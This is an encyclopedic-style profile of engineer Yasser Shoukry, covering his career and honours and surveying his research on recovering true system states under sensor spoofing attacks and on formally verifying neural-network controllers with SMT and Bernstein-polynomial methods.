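# Yasser Shoukry: career, research on secure and verified control systems, and public views on AI safety

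## Career, honours and collaborators

Yasser Shoukry is an electrical engineer and computer scientist. He is an associate professor at the University of California, Irvine, where he runs the Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems Lab. A cyber-physical system is a machine or network, such as a car, drone or power grid, in which software reads sensors and controls physical equipment. Shoukry's research has mainly examined how to keep such a system working when an attacker falsifies readings from some of its sensors, and how to prove mathematically that a neural network controlling it will not make a dangerous decision.

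### An example: a car that brakes by itself

In a car with automatic emergency braking, for example, radar measures the gap to whatever is ahead, wheel sensors measure the speed, and a computer reads both ten times a second and works the brakes. The car's state is the set of quantities that describe it at one moment, here the gap and the speed. The controller is the program that turns sensor readings into commands. A very crude controller would brake fully once the gap is 30 metres or less. The specification is the precise requirement the system has to meet, for instance that the car stops short of a stationary obstacle from any speed up to 20 metres a second (72 km/h) and any starting gap of at least 30 metres.

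An engineer could test this car by driving it at a foam wall at three or four different speeds. Formal verification means proving that the system meets the specification for every input in the stated range, including all the speeds that nobody drove. In this case the proof is short. A car moving at speed v and slowing at a steady rate a needs v²/2a metres to stop. If the brakes take 8 metres a second off the speed every second, the car needs 400/16 = 25 metres from its top speed and less from any other. The computer reads the radar only every tenth of a second, and in that time the car can cover 2 metres, so at worst the braking starts at 28 metres instead of 30. That still leaves 3 metres to spare. (The proof supposes a dry road and brakes that bite at once. On ice it is worth nothing.)

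The argument needed both facts about the software, such as how often it reads the radar, and facts about the physics, such as how hard the brakes grip. In *RampoNN*, Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025) describe the general case with two equations, slightly simplified here as x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) and u(t) = g(x(t)). The next state x depends on the present state and the command u, which itself depends on the present state. A check of the code that ignores the physics can therefore miss a fault. Commands that are each harmless can also add up to an accident over time. If the program can take any of k branches in each cycle, there are k to the power H possible sequences over H cycles. With three branches and ten cycles, which is one second of driving, there are 59,049 sequences.

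The short proof would no longer work if a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers replaced the 30-metre rule, because no such line of algebra would cover the network. It would also fail if an attacker fed the radar false distances, because the controller would then be acting on a state that the car was not in. Shoukry was publishing on false sensor readings by 2014 and on neural-network controllers by the end of 2018.

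### From Cairo to Los Angeles

Shoukry earned a bachelor's degree in computer and systems engineering from Ain Shams University in Cairo in 2007 and a master's degree there in 2010 under Sherif Hammad and Watheq El-Kharashi, according to *Yasser Shoukry Sakr*, his student page at CyPhy Lab, his doctoral laboratory. His master's thesis was titled "Model Predictive Control (MPC) on Chip". In model predictive control, a controller uses a model of the machine to predict the results of different sequences of commands, solves an optimisation problem to choose the best sequence, carries out only its first command, and then repeats the process with new sensor readings. Chemical plants have used the method for decades, but a plant may allow minutes for each cycle. On a fast machine the calculation has to finish within milliseconds, which explains the interest in running it on dedicated hardware.

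Shoukry spent four years as a research and development engineer in automotive embedded systems, the small computers inside a car's equipment, according to the biography for *Attack-Resilient and Privacy-Preserving Cyber-Physical Systems*, a talk from his time at Maryland. CyPhy Lab names one employer, Mentor Graphics Egypt, part of an American maker of chip-design software. He worked there on embedded software and on model-driven architecture, in which engineers derive the code from a design model. Four years in industry would fill all the time between his first degree and his start at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2011, so he presumably did his master's and worked as a research and teaching assistant at Ain Shams while holding the job.

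Paulo Tabuada and Mani Srivastava supervised Shoukry's doctorate. Early on, his listed interests were control theory, embedded systems and the fast navigation of unmanned ground and air vehicles, and did not include security. He finished in 2015 with a dissertation titled "Security and Privacy in Cyber Physical Systems: Attacks and Countermeasures".

### Berkeley, Penn, Maryland and Irvine

From September 2015 to July 2017, Shoukry held a joint postdoctoral post at UC Berkeley, UCLA and the University of Pennsylvania. The dates come from his biography for a later talk, *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems*, at KAUST, a science university in Saudi Arabia. On his old Maryland page at the Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems Lab, he lists his mentors as Sanjit Seshia at Berkeley, George Pappas at Penn and, again, Tabuada at UCLA.

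He joined the University of Maryland, College Park, as an assistant professor in August 2017 and ran his lab there under its present name, the Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems Lab. Its early funding was mostly for security work. The lab's *Recent News* lists a one-year grant from the defence company Northrop Grumman in January 2018, shared with P. S. Krishnaprasad, for "Attack-Resilient Law-Enforcement Drones", and a three-year National Science Foundation (NSF) project with Krishnaprasad that September. Another Northrop Grumman grant, with Nuno Martins, was for the security of networked industrial equipment. In December 2018, a leading conference on hybrid systems accepted the group's paper "Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems", a sign of the lab's later direction.

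Shoukry stayed at Maryland for two years and kept the lab's name when he moved to Irvine. He was at Irvine by 8 November 2019, when he gave a seminar at Georgia Tech titled *Formal Verification of End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

The year of his promotion to associate professor is uncertain. He was still an assistant professor in August 2021, and the biography for his KAUST talk gives the same rank. The talk was on Monday 28 November, which must have been in 2022 because the biography includes an award from 2021. He is listed as an associate professor in the 2025–26 catalogue of UC Irvine's *Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science* (2025) and, as of June 2026, in the staff directory, UC Irvine's *Electrical Engineering and Computer Science Faculty & Staff*. Neither gives a date for the promotion, so it probably happened between late 2022 and 2025. The earlier limit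 depends on the KAUST biography, which may have been out of date.

### Honours

Shoukry's earliest recorded honour is the UCLA Chancellor's Prize for 2011/2012, at the start of his doctorate. In 2015 he led a team from UCLA, Caltech and Carnegie Mellon that won an NSF research challenge for early-career investigators. The team then represented the NSF programme in a "global cities" contest run by NIST, the US standards institute, to promote networked devices in city services. UCLA's electrical engineering department gave him its Distinguished Dissertation Award in 2016.

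In April 2016 Shoukry and seven co-authors won the best paper award at the International Conference on Cyber-Physical Systems (ICCPS) in Vienna. TerraSwarm (2016), a research centre that helped fund the work, identifies the paper as "SMT-Based Observer Design for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks". It is about recovering a system's true state when an attacker controls some of the sensors. In 2017 he won a best demonstration award at IPSN, a conference on sensor networks. His biographies list the award without naming the demonstration.

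Shoukry's largest honour is a grant, the NSF's Faculty Early Career Development (CAREER) award, which funds junior faculty who propose a combined programme of research and teaching. His five-year award was titled "Decision Procedures for High-Assurance, AI-Controlled, Cyber-Physical Systems". The research was on methods for analysing an AI controller together with the physical machine it controls, and the teaching involved graduate, undergraduate and high-school students.

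The lab's news page dates the NSF CAREER award to February 2018, but the correct year is 2019. The page runs from newest to oldest and lists the award above an entry for December 2018, and the University of Maryland department's notice, *Shoukry Wins NSF CAREER Award* (2019), came out on 12 February 2019. The Northrop Grumman grant with Martins has the same "Feb 2018" label and the same position on the page, so it also belongs in 2019.

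The grant also has two numbers, each with its own record on CPS-VO, an online hub for research in the field. The *CAREER* entry for Maryland lists number 1845194 and a term from 1 May 2019 to 30 April 2024. The entry for Irvine lists number 2002405 and a term from 1 October 2019 to the same end date. These are almost certainly one award, although neither entry mentions a transfer. The title, investigator and end date match, and the later term starts at about the time Shoukry changed universities. The NSF ordinarily issues a new number when a grant follows its holder to another institution. A poster from Irvine, Shoukry's *CAREER*, still has the old number.

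Maryland also gave Shoukry its George Corcoran Memorial Award in 2019 for his courses and leadership in cyber-physical systems and networked devices. The University of Maryland's *Faculty, Staff, and Students Honored at Department Awards Reception* (2005) describes it as an annual award to a young faculty member for exemplary teaching and educational leadership.

In 2021 he won the Early-Career Award of the technical committee on cyber-physical systems at the IEEE, the international society of electrical engineers. The selection committee cited his "contributions to the theory and design of safe learning-enabled cyberphysical systems" (UC Irvine, *Shoukry's Research on Safe Cyberphysical Systems Earns IEEE Early Career Award*, 2021). Learning-enabled systems contain a trained component, such as a neural network. The award therefore honours a later line of work than the ICCPS prize did. Pramod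 Khargonekar, then Irvine's vice chancellor for research, nominated him in a letter, pointing to more than 1,500 citations of his work. Because Khargonekar was advocating for a colleague, the committee's stated reason is better evidence of how the field regarded the work.

### Collaborators

Tabuada has been Shoukry's most constant collaborator. He supervised Shoukry's doctorate, mentored him as a postdoc, and co-wrote the main papers on sensor attacks with him. Tabuada is a control theorist, and control theory addresses when a system's state can be recovered at all from partly false readings. Srivastava works on embedded systems and sensor networks, the hardware on which such attacks take place.

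The Berkeley group brought tools from computer science. Seshia works on formal verification and on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a way of solving problems that mix yes-or-no choices with arithmetic by pairing a logic solver with a numerical one. Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli is one of the founders of automated chip design, where engineers had to learn early how to check systems too large to test by hand. Pierluigi Nuzzo, then also at Berkeley, worked on design methods for cyber-physical systems. All three were writing with Shoukry before he had his doctorate, so his postdoctoral post continued an existing partnership. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2014), which they and Tabuada co-wrote with him, applied SMT to the sensor problem.

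The prize-winning paper brought in control theorists from elsewhere. A journal version, *SMT-Based Observer Design for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Chong and colleagues, 2016), lists Michelle Chong at Lund, Masashi Wakaiki at Chiba and João Hespanha of UC Santa Barbara as co-authors. An observer is a program that works out a system's state from its sensor readings. Papers with six or eight authors rarely record who did what, so the individual contributions here are inferred more from each person's expertise than from any signed account. Pappas, who works on control and robotics, later joined Shoukry, Tabuada and the three from Berkeley on the paper that set out satisfiability modulo convex programming, a version of SMT in which the numerical part is a convex optimisation problem.

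Judging by published work, Shoukry's closest senior colleague at Irvine is Mohammad Al Faruque, who won the same IEEE award in 2018 and whose specialities include the security of cyber-physical systems. The two wrote *RampoNN* with Kohei Tsujio, also at Irvine. The program searches control code for faults that can cause physical harm, and Tsujio and colleagues tested it on a water tank and a car engine. It uses DeepBern-Nets, neural networks whose activation functions (the curves each unit applies to its input) are Bernstein polynomials, chosen because their range is easy to bound. The Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems Lab publishes the code for these networks.

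Doctoral students did much of that groundwork. Haitham Khedr developed DeepBern-Nets with Shoukry, his supervisor. Khedr's earlier career was much like Shoukry's. He took a degree at Ain Shams, worked in industry for two years on automotive and traffic safety, and spent a year in the Maryland group before moving to Irvine. Wael Fatnassi worked with both of them on using Bernstein polynomials to bound a neural network's outputs.

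## Finding the true state when some sensors lie

### Spoofed sensors

Encryption can't stop an attacker who changes the magnetic field, light or sound around a sensor, because the reading is already false before it is encrypted. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2013) showed in *Non-invasive Spoofing Attacks for Anti-lock Braking Systems* that a car's brakes can have this weakness. Anti-lock brakes compare each wheel's speed with the car's and ease off any wheel that is about to lock. On a bench rig with two Mazda RX-7 wheel sensors, the researchers made one sensor report almost exactly the speed they had chosen, without altering the sensor or its wiring. They then fed a false wheel speed into CarSim, an industrial driving simulator. In the simulation, the driver braked on a patch of ice, the brake computer left the right rear wheel unbraked because of the false reading, and the car slid off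 the road.

Shoukry and other UCLA researchers developed PyCRA (2015) to defend active sensors, which send out a signal and measure what comes back, as radar does. At random moments the sensor stops transmitting. A genuine echo then stops too, so any signal that remains must come from somebody else. An attacker can try to go quiet at the same moment but needs a little time to notice the silence, and PyCRA checks for a signal in that gap. The group demonstrated it on magnetic sensors and RFID tags. In *Sampling Race* (2016), Shin, Son and colleagues built the same check into a medical drop counter and bypassed it completely with cheap electronics. They concluded that no robust, general defence against spoofing of active sensors existed at the time.

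Shoukry's main work in these years was on secure state estimation. He assumed that some false readings get through and looked for ways to recover the true state anyway.

### The model

The standard form of the problem has two equations:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

The first equation describes the physics. The state x(t) is a list of n numbers, u(t) is the command, and A and B are tables of fixed numbers that determine how the two produce the next state. The second equation describes the measurements. The list y(t) holds the readings of p sensors, C determines what each would read if nobody interfered, and e(t) is what the attacker adds to each reading, which is zero for sensors not under attack.

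In their 2014 paper on secure state estimation, Shoukry and colleagues assumed only that at most s sensors are under attack, without knowing which. The false values could be of any size and change in any way. The method collects several readings from each sensor because one is often too few to determine the state. A GPS receiver, for example, measures only position, but two positions a tenth of a second apart also give a speed.

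### When there is only one answer

When an attacker controls s sensors, the readings determine a single state if and only if the state can still be recovered after removing any 2s sensors.

If the condition fails, two different states, P and Q, give the same readings on every sensor outside some group of 2s. That group can be split into two halves of s sensors each. If the true state is P, the attacker can make the first half read as it would under Q. If the true state is Q, the attacker can make the second half read as it would under P. In both cases the first half matches Q, the second half matches P, and the other sensors match both. The readings are identical, so no algorithm can tell the two cases apart.

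If the condition holds, this cannot happen. Any explanation of the readings excludes at most s sensors, so two explanations together exclude at most 2s. The remaining sensors, at least p − 2s of them, are consistent with both explanations and are enough to determine the state, so both explanations must give the same state. It also follows that nobody can recover the state once an attacker controls half the sensors or more.

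The condition guarantees that an answer exists but not that anyone can find it quickly. The obvious method is to try every possible set of attacked sensors and test whether the others agree. With 20 sensors and 8 under attack, there are 125,970 sets, so a controller that acts ten times a second would need well over a million tests a second. In their 2016 paper on the SMT-based observer, Shoukry and colleagues calculated that there are about 2 × 10^107 sets with 500 sensors and 100 under attack.

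### Guess, test, learn

The 2014 algorithm, IMHOTEP-SMT, is named after the ancient Egyptian architect and engineer. It gives each sensor a yes-or-no variable for whether it is under attack, then repeats a short cycle.

1. A logic solver picks any set of honest sensors that the rules so far allow. At the start there is only one rule, that at most s sensors are under attack.
2. A numerical solver finds the state that best fits the readings of those sensors, by least squares. If the fit is exact, the algorithm stops and returns that state.
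3. If the fit is not exact, the algorithm looks for a small group of sensors within the set that cannot all be honest. It takes the p − 2s sensors that fit best, adds the one that fits worst, and tests this smaller group. If the group agrees, it swaps in the next worst, and so on until it finds a conflict.
4. The logic solver receives a new rule, that at least one sensor in the conflicting group is under attack, and guesses again.

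For example, three sensors might read a constant quantity as 5, 5 and 9, with at most one under attack. The condition holds because any single sensor is enough to give the quantity. If the solver first guesses that none is under attack, the best fit is the average, 6.33, which matches none of the readings, so the guess fails. Here p − 2s is 1, so the algorithm pairs a best-fitting sensor, say the first, with the worst, the third. Their readings of 5 and 9 conflict, which gives a new rule that the first or the third is under attack. This also rules out the guess that only the second is under attack. If the solver next guesses that only the first is under attack, the remaining readings of 5 and 9 conflict again, so the second or the third must be under attack. The third is the only single sensor that satisfies both rules. The other two agree, so the answer is 5.

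If the only two sensors read 5 and 9, the true value could be 5, with the second sensor false, or 9, with the first false. Removing 2s = 2 sensors leaves none, so the condition fails and no computation can determine which value is correct.

The small conflicting groups matter much more when there are many sensors. With 20 sensors and 8 under attack, each guess treats 12 as honest. A failed test of those 12 would rule out only that one choice of eight. But Shoukry and colleagues proved that a failed guess always contains a conflict among at most p − 2s + 1 sensors, which here is five. A conflict among five sensors rules out all 6,435 guesses that treat those five as honest.

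Real sensors are also noisy, so their readings rarely fit any state exactly. The version of the algorithm for noisy sensors accepts a state if its mismatch with the readings is within a known bound on the noise. This lets an attacker hide a small false value among the noise, but the resulting error in the state can grow only in proportion to the noise. The error can be largest in systems where a few sensors supply most of the information about the state.

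### What the experiments found

The 2014 tests compared IMHOTEP-SMT with three other methods. The first was a convex relaxation, which replaces the number of attacked sensors with a smoother quantity that is easier to minimise. The second was ETPG, an earlier algorithm by Shoukry and Tabuada, whose guarantees hold only for systems that meet stricter conditions. The third expressed the problem as a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and used the commercial solver Gurobi.

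This last approach ignores a sensor under attack by letting its mismatch rise to some large constant M, but the M someone chooses may be too small. In the example of 5, 5 and 9, the false sensor is off by 4, so setting M to 3 would exclude the right answer. Shoukry and colleagues assume no limit on the size of an attack, so no choice of M is always safe.

One series of tests held the number of sensors at 20 and raised the number of state variables from 10 to 150. Another held the number of state variables at 50 and raised the number of sensors from 3 to 150. The text gives the attacked share as half, which would violate the 2s condition. The figure captions in a shorter version, Shoukry, Puggelli and colleagues (2015), *Sound and Complete State Estimation for Linear Dynamical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*, give more plausible values, with s equal to 5 in the first series and one less than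 half the number of sensors in the second.

IMHOTEP-SMT was faster than ETPG and the convex relaxation in every test. The relaxation also returned wrong states in several tests, and the error axis on the plot runs to 15,000 times the size of the true state. IMHOTEP-SMT scaled better than Gurobi with the number of state variables, but Gurobi scaled better with the number of sensors.

In a separate test on systems including one with 60 sensors and 25 state variables, using the small conflicting groups cut the number of guesses by a factor of 50 on average. A further shortcut raised that factor to 75. With this shortcut, if p − 2s sensors are all consistent with one state, the algorithm marks them as unattacked and searches only the rest. This is safe only if the state can still be recovered after any 3s sensors are removed, since otherwise attacked sensors could be consistent with the same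 false state.

The researchers also ran the algorithm on a model of a small ground vehicle driving round a square with 5-metre sides. A GPS receiver measured its position and two encoders on the motors measured its speed. The attacker switched between the encoders, first adding random noise, then adding a jump followed by a steady drift, and finally replaying old speeds. The algorithm recovered the state and identified the attacked encoder.

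The result depends on the GPS readings never having been corrupted. If an attacker added 5 metres to every GPS reading, the readings from all three sensors would still fit a single state, in which the vehicle moves at the same speed but is 5 metres further on. The 2s condition fails for this vehicle once the GPS is open to attack, because an encoder on its own cannot give a position.

### From a window of readings to a running estimate

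IMHOTEP-SMT uses only a short window of recent readings. An observer updates its estimate with every new reading and so averages out noise over time, but the known designs needed a separate observer for each possible set of uncorrupted sensors. In the prize-winning 2016 paper, Shoukry and colleagues replaced these observers with one shared calculation that gives the estimate for any chosen set. Its memory use grows in proportion to the number of sensors instead of exponentially. The program then finds the uncorrupted set using the same guess-and-learn cycle.

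They tried a strict version, which searches at every time step until it finds a consistent set, and a relaxed one, which makes one guess per step and continues at the next. The relaxed version can give a poor estimate for a while, but it converges on the true state, and it ran at least ten times faster than the alternatives. With 5,000 sensors and 100 under attack, it took about 274 seconds in the worst case. The paper presents the method as suitable for large systems, which may be true of slow ones, but four and a half minutes is far too long for a car and probably for many faults on a power grid.

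The researchers tested accuracy on joined copies of a standard model grid, with model errors and sensor noise. With 35 sensors and 10 under attack, the older windowed algorithm was slightly better, with an error of 0.461 compared with the observer's 0.520. With 385 sensors and 110 under attack, the observer's error was 1.363 and the older algorithm's was 9.297.

### SMC: the same method for other problems

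The guess-and-learn cycle doesn't depend on sensors, and Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017) turned it into a general technique, satisfiability modulo convex programming, in *SMC*. The yes-or-no variables can stand for anything, and the conditions on the state can be any convex constraints. A constraint is convex if, whenever two points satisfy it, every point on the straight line between them does too. For example, requiring a point to lie inside a circle is a convex constraint, but requiring it to lie outside is not.

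The logic may combine these constraints with "and" and "or" but may not negate them, because "not inside the circle" describes the region outside it, which is not convex. Under this restriction, the problem that remains is convex whatever values the logic solver picks, and standard software solves convex problems quickly and reliably. The researchers proved that this is the broadest class of formulas for which solving a finite number of convex problems is always enough.

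In one of their examples, a robot must reach a target without hitting anything. "Stay out of the obstacle" is a negated constraint, so they divide the free space into convex regions and require the robot to be in one of them at each step. The logic solver proposes a sequence of neighbouring regions, and the convex solver checks whether the robot can follow it with its limited force. If the robot cannot get through the first three regions, the solver rules out every route that starts with those three at once. For problems ordered in this way, one convex calculation finds the smallest conflict.

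The journal version, also titled *SMC* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2018), adds a spacecraft-docking problem and treats the earlier sensor algorithm as a special case. In its comparisons, SMC was faster than mixed-integer solvers when there were many yes-or-no variables and constraints, though the solvers could be faster when the logic was simple. Shoukry later applied SMC to neural-network controllers.

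### Limits

The guarantees for sensors hold only if the model's A, B and C are known and the system is linear, or close enough to linear that a bound on the noise covers the difference. Shoukry and colleagues left nonlinear systems to future work.

They also need a correct value for s, which depends on a judgement about the attacker that no algorithm can fully check. If the three sensors had read 5, 7 and 9, at least two would have to be false, which would show that s was too low. But if an attacker controlled both of the sensors that read 5, the algorithm would return 5 with no sign of trouble. This is a concern for machines with several sensors of the same make, such as the wheel sensors on a car, because an attack that works on one will probably work on the others.

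The search can also still be slow. In the worst case, it can take as many guesses as there are ways to choose p − 2s + 1 sensors from p. For 20 sensors with s = 8, that is 15,504 guesses, compared with 125,970 for trying every combination. For the 60-sensor system in the 2014 tests, with s = 20, it is about 8 × 10^15, which is no better than trying every combination. The researchers measured the fifty-fold saving on that system but did not prove it. In the 2016 speed tests, they picked the attacked sensors at random, and an attacker who knew the algorithm might pick a harder set.

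## Proving that a neural-network controller is safe

### A robot that steers by laser

At Maryland, Shoukry moved from studying false sensor readings to studying neural-network controllers, which nobody can check by reading the code. His group's first example was a robot that must move around a flat space without hitting anything. It carries a LiDAR scanner, which sends out laser beams in fixed directions and measures the distance to the nearest surface along each one. A neural network turns those distances into commands. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018) set out to compute the starting states from which the robot is certain never to collide.

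Most verification of neural networks at the time covered only the network and proved that its outputs stay within some range when its inputs do. As with the braking car, that leaves out the physics, so Sun and colleagues analysed the network, the scanner and the robot's motion together. Shoukry's CAREER project, which began the following year, had the same aim. The "decision procedures" in its title are algorithms that answer a yes-or-no question.

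A proof needs a formula for what the scanner measures at each position, but the measured distance jumps when a beam moves past the corner of one obstacle and hits the next. Sun and colleagues therefore drew a line from every obstacle corner, backwards along each beam direction, until it met something solid. These lines divide the floor into regions where each beam always hits the same flat surface, so within a region the point it hits is a linear function of the robot's position.

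They then checked pairs of regions to see whether the robot could get from the first to the second in one step. The program first assumes that every such move is possible, then deletes those it can prove impossible. It marks regions that contain obstacles as unsafe, then keeps marking any region with a remaining move into an unsafe one until there are no more to mark. The robot can safely start from any region still unmarked. The method is cautious, because one dangerous position is enough to mark its whole region unsafe.

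The guarantee applies to an idealised robot that moves according to known linear equations, with a scanner that always faces the same way and measures exactly. The obstacles have flat sides and known positions. Real scanners also produced more data than verification tools could handle. *Case Study* (2019) tested such tools on a small autonomous racing car whose scanner had 1,081 beams, and verifying a controller that used them all was well beyond any tool of the time.

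### Why the cases multiply

The hard part is deciding whether a move is possible, because that depends on the neural network. Each hidden neuron in the robot's controller is a rectified linear unit (ReLU). It adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive (the neuron is "on") or zero otherwise ("off"). Once we know which neurons are on, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But M neurons have 2^M combinations of on and off, which is about a million for 20 neurons and about 10^30 for 100.

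Sun and colleagues handled this with SMC, giving each neuron a yes-or-no variable. The logic solver picks a combination of values, and the convex solver checks whether any position in the first region would produce that combination and move the robot into the second. As with the sensors, each failed combination rules out many others. The program also computes in advance which combinations cannot occur in a given region and reuses the result for every move out of it. In the worst case, the number of combinations still doubles with each extra neuron.

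A quicker approach skips the cases and tracks only the range of each neuron's output. Suppose a network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each neuron's output ranges from 0 to 1, so adding the ranges gives a bound of 0 to 2. But the two neurons are never on together, so the true range is 0 to 1. Errors like this build up from layer to layer and from one time step to the next, until the bound is too wide to prove the controller safe.

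Some networks are easier to verify than others. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* proves that the work of verifying shallow and "two-level lattice" ReLU networks grows only polynomially with the number of neurons, as long as everything else about the problem stays fixed. At Irvine, Shoukry and his students later changed the neurons themselves.

### Bernstein polynomials

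A Bernstein polynomial of degree n on an interval [l, u] is a sum of n + 1 fixed curves, each multiplied by a coefficient c_k:

p(z) = Σ c_k · C(n,k) · (z − l)^k · (u − z)^(n−k) / (u − l)^n, with k running from 0 to n

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Everywhere in the interval, the fixed curves are zero or positive and add up to 1, so the polynomial is a weighted average of its coefficients. Its value therefore always lies between the smallest and largest coefficients, inclusive.

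For example, with degree 2 on [0, 1] and coefficients 0, 1 and 0, the formula gives p(z) = 2z(1 − z). The coefficients bound its values between 0 and 1, but its maximum is only 0.5, at z = 0.5. Halving the interval gives a tighter bound. The averages of neighbouring coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5, and the average of those is also 0.5, so the coefficients become 0, 0.5, 0.5 on the left half and 0.5, 0.5, 0 on the right. Both halves have the bound [0, 0.5], which is the exact range.

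*BERN-NN* (2022), which Fatnassi and Yamamoto wrote with Khedr and Shoukry, applied this to ordinary ReLU networks. The Bernstein polynomial of a ReLU always lies on or above it, and shifting the polynomial down by its value at zero gives a curve that lies on or below it. For inputs between −6 and 10, the area between the two curves is 37.5 with degree 2 and 16.9 with degree 8. The paper gives 80 for straight-line bounds, with zero as the lower line. The line y = x is also a valid lower bound and reduces that area to 48.

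They compared four tools on six benchmark controllers with two to four inputs, and BERN-NN gave the tightest bounds on five. The closest alternative was symbolic interval analysis, a simpler and much faster method, on four controllers and alpha-CROWN, the bounding method behind the winner of a 2022 verification contest, on the other two. On one controller the volume between the bounds, which is smaller when they are tighter, was 6.21 for BERN-NN, 9.41 for symbolic interval analysis and 17.04 for alpha-CROWN. On another it was 5.4 for BERN-NN and 5.50 for alpha-CROWN, and on a third alpha-CROWN had the tighter bounds, with 0.73 against 0.81. On the controller with the widest layers, BERN-NN took 41.7 seconds and alpha-CROWN 3.8. BERN-NN's running time also rises steeply beyond about seven inputs, so it suits small controllers better than networks that read images or laser scans.

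### Networks designed for verification

Khedr and Shoukry (2023), in *DeepBern-Nets*, avoided the approximation by training networks with Bernstein polynomials as their activation functions. Training adjusts each neuron's coefficients along with the network's weights. High-degree polynomials usually make training unstable because their slopes can become enormous, but the coefficients of a Bernstein polynomial also limit its slope. The training program must track the range of inputs each neuron can receive, which adds between 0.2 and 5 times the ordinary training time. After training, each neuron's smallest and largest coefficients bound its output. For a narrower set of inputs, the program recalculates the coefficients on a smaller interval, as in the example of the hump.

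The main experiments were on image classifiers. Khedr and Shoukry wanted to prove that no small change to an image's pixels could change the label, and trained networks with activations of degree 2 to 6 on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). A standard interval method that didn't use the Bernstein property could not certify any of these networks, while theirs certified a high share of the test images. Because both methods analysed the same networks, the comparison shows how much the property adds to the analysis, but not whether a DeepBern-Net is better than a ReLU network. When Khedr and Shoukry also used the bounds during training, to reward networks that are easy to certify, their results were about as good as those of other leading methods.

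The bound in the ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) example also stays loose despite this property, because the method still adds the neurons' ranges as if each neuron could reach its extreme independently of the others.

### RampoNN: finding faults in control code

In RampoNN, from November 2025, the controller is ordinary code and the neural network stands in for the physical machine. Tsujio and colleagues trained DeepBern-Nets on simulations of a water tank and a car engine, to serve as surrogates that can be analysed in place of the real systems. A second network scores each run against the specification, with a positive score if the run meets it and a negative score if the run breaks it. For instance, the tank's level must stay at or below 8 for 30 seconds, so a run that peaks at 7.2 scores 0.8.

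An SMT solver first finds the range of commands that each branch of the code can issue. The program then bounds the score for groups of branch sequences at once. If the lower bound is positive, the program drops the group. With three branches and ten cycles, dropping all the sequences that start with one branch removes 19,683 of the 59,049 sequences. The program splits uncertain groups further and passes whatever remains to S-TaLiRo, an existing tool that searches simulations for an actual violation.

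This works only if the bounds are tight. Tsujio and colleagues estimated the true range of the engine model's outputs by random sampling and compared it with the computed bounds. The figures below are the volume of the computed set divided by the volume of the sampled set, for networks of the same shape.

| Hidden layers | ReLU network | DeepBern-Net |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 256 neurons | 3.9 | 2.4 |
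| 4 layers of 512 | 25 | 3.1 |
| 4 layers of 1,024 | 155 | 5.0 |
| 4 layers of 2,048 (degree 4) | 8,472 | 7.7 |
| 5 layers of 2,048 (degree 8) | 18,701 | 20 |

The paper describes the last DeepBern-Net bound as about 19% too large, but the bound is twenty times too large according to the volumes it reports. It is still far tighter than the ReLU bound.

Some of the gap may come from training. The range of a single ReLU is as easy to find as that of a Bernstein polynomial, so the Bernstein property can't fully explain such a large difference. Tsujio and colleagues tried many training settings, but their ReLU models of the water tank still had a mean squared error between 0.62 and 1.29, compared with about 0.025 for the DeepBern-Nets. A network with tens of thousands of adjustable numbers should be able to model one water level much better.

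RampoNN cut the time to find faults by up to 98.27%. The researchers varied the number of cycles from two to ten and gave each method three hours. S-TaLiRo on its own timed out before it found any of the faults that take many cycles to appear. A version of RampoNN with ReLU networks ruled out almost nothing and found no faults. Rampo, the group's earlier program, searched the whole tree of branches but found fewer faults than RampoNN. Only RampoNN found the deepest faults in the engine.

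The researchers also used RampoNN to repair an engine controller. The specification required the speed to stay below 100 miles an hour or the engine to stay below 4,300 revolutions a minute. RampoNN took 40 seconds to find a run in which the first version of the code broke this rule. The second version had a separate branch for speeds above 80, and RampoNN took about a minute to find a new fault in the switch between the branches. The third version had four branches, and a 17-minute search found no faults.

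That last result is weaker than a proof because S-TaLiRo searches partly at random, so it can miss a violation in the sequences that the bounds leave uncertain. RampoNN also needs a limit on how far the surrogate network can differ from the real machine. It widens its bounds by this limit at every step, but Tsujio and colleagues assume the limit is known.

### BernBRS: working backwards from an accident

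RampoNN computes forward reachable sets, meaning all the outputs that a given set of inputs can produce. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) computes backward reachable sets, meaning all the inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. If the output is a robot falling over, the backward reachable set contains every starting state that ends in a fall.

These sets can consist of separate pieces. For example, if the hump 2z(1 − z) is the whole network and the target is any output of 0.4 or less, the inputs that reach the target run from 0 to about 0.276 and from about 0.724 to 1. BernBRS bounds such a set with an inner set, whose inputs are all guaranteed to reach the target, and an outer set, which contains every input that reaches it.

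On [0, 0.25] the coefficients are 0, 0.25 and 0.375, all below 0.4, so that whole piece belongs to the inner set. On [0.25, 0.5] they range from 0.375 to 0.5, on both sides of 0.4, so the piece needs splitting. Its right half, from 0.375 to 0.5, has coefficients of at least 0.469 and is excluded, while its left half stays undecided. By symmetry, the inner set is now [0, 0.25] and [0.75, 1], and the outer set is [0, 0.375] and [0.625, 1]. The inner set covers 90% of the true set (an "inner ratio" of 0.90), and the true set covers 74% of the outer set (an "outer ratio" of 0.74). Both ratios would be 1 if the inner and outer sets matched the true set exactly.

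With hundreds of neurons, splitting every range in two would produce far too many pieces. BernBRS instead estimates which split will narrow the bounds most, and can split either an input or the ranges of several neurons. It also works backwards through the layers to discard inputs that cannot reach the target. Its bounds are linear functions of the input, so they keep some of the links between neurons that plain interval bounds lose in the ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) calculation.

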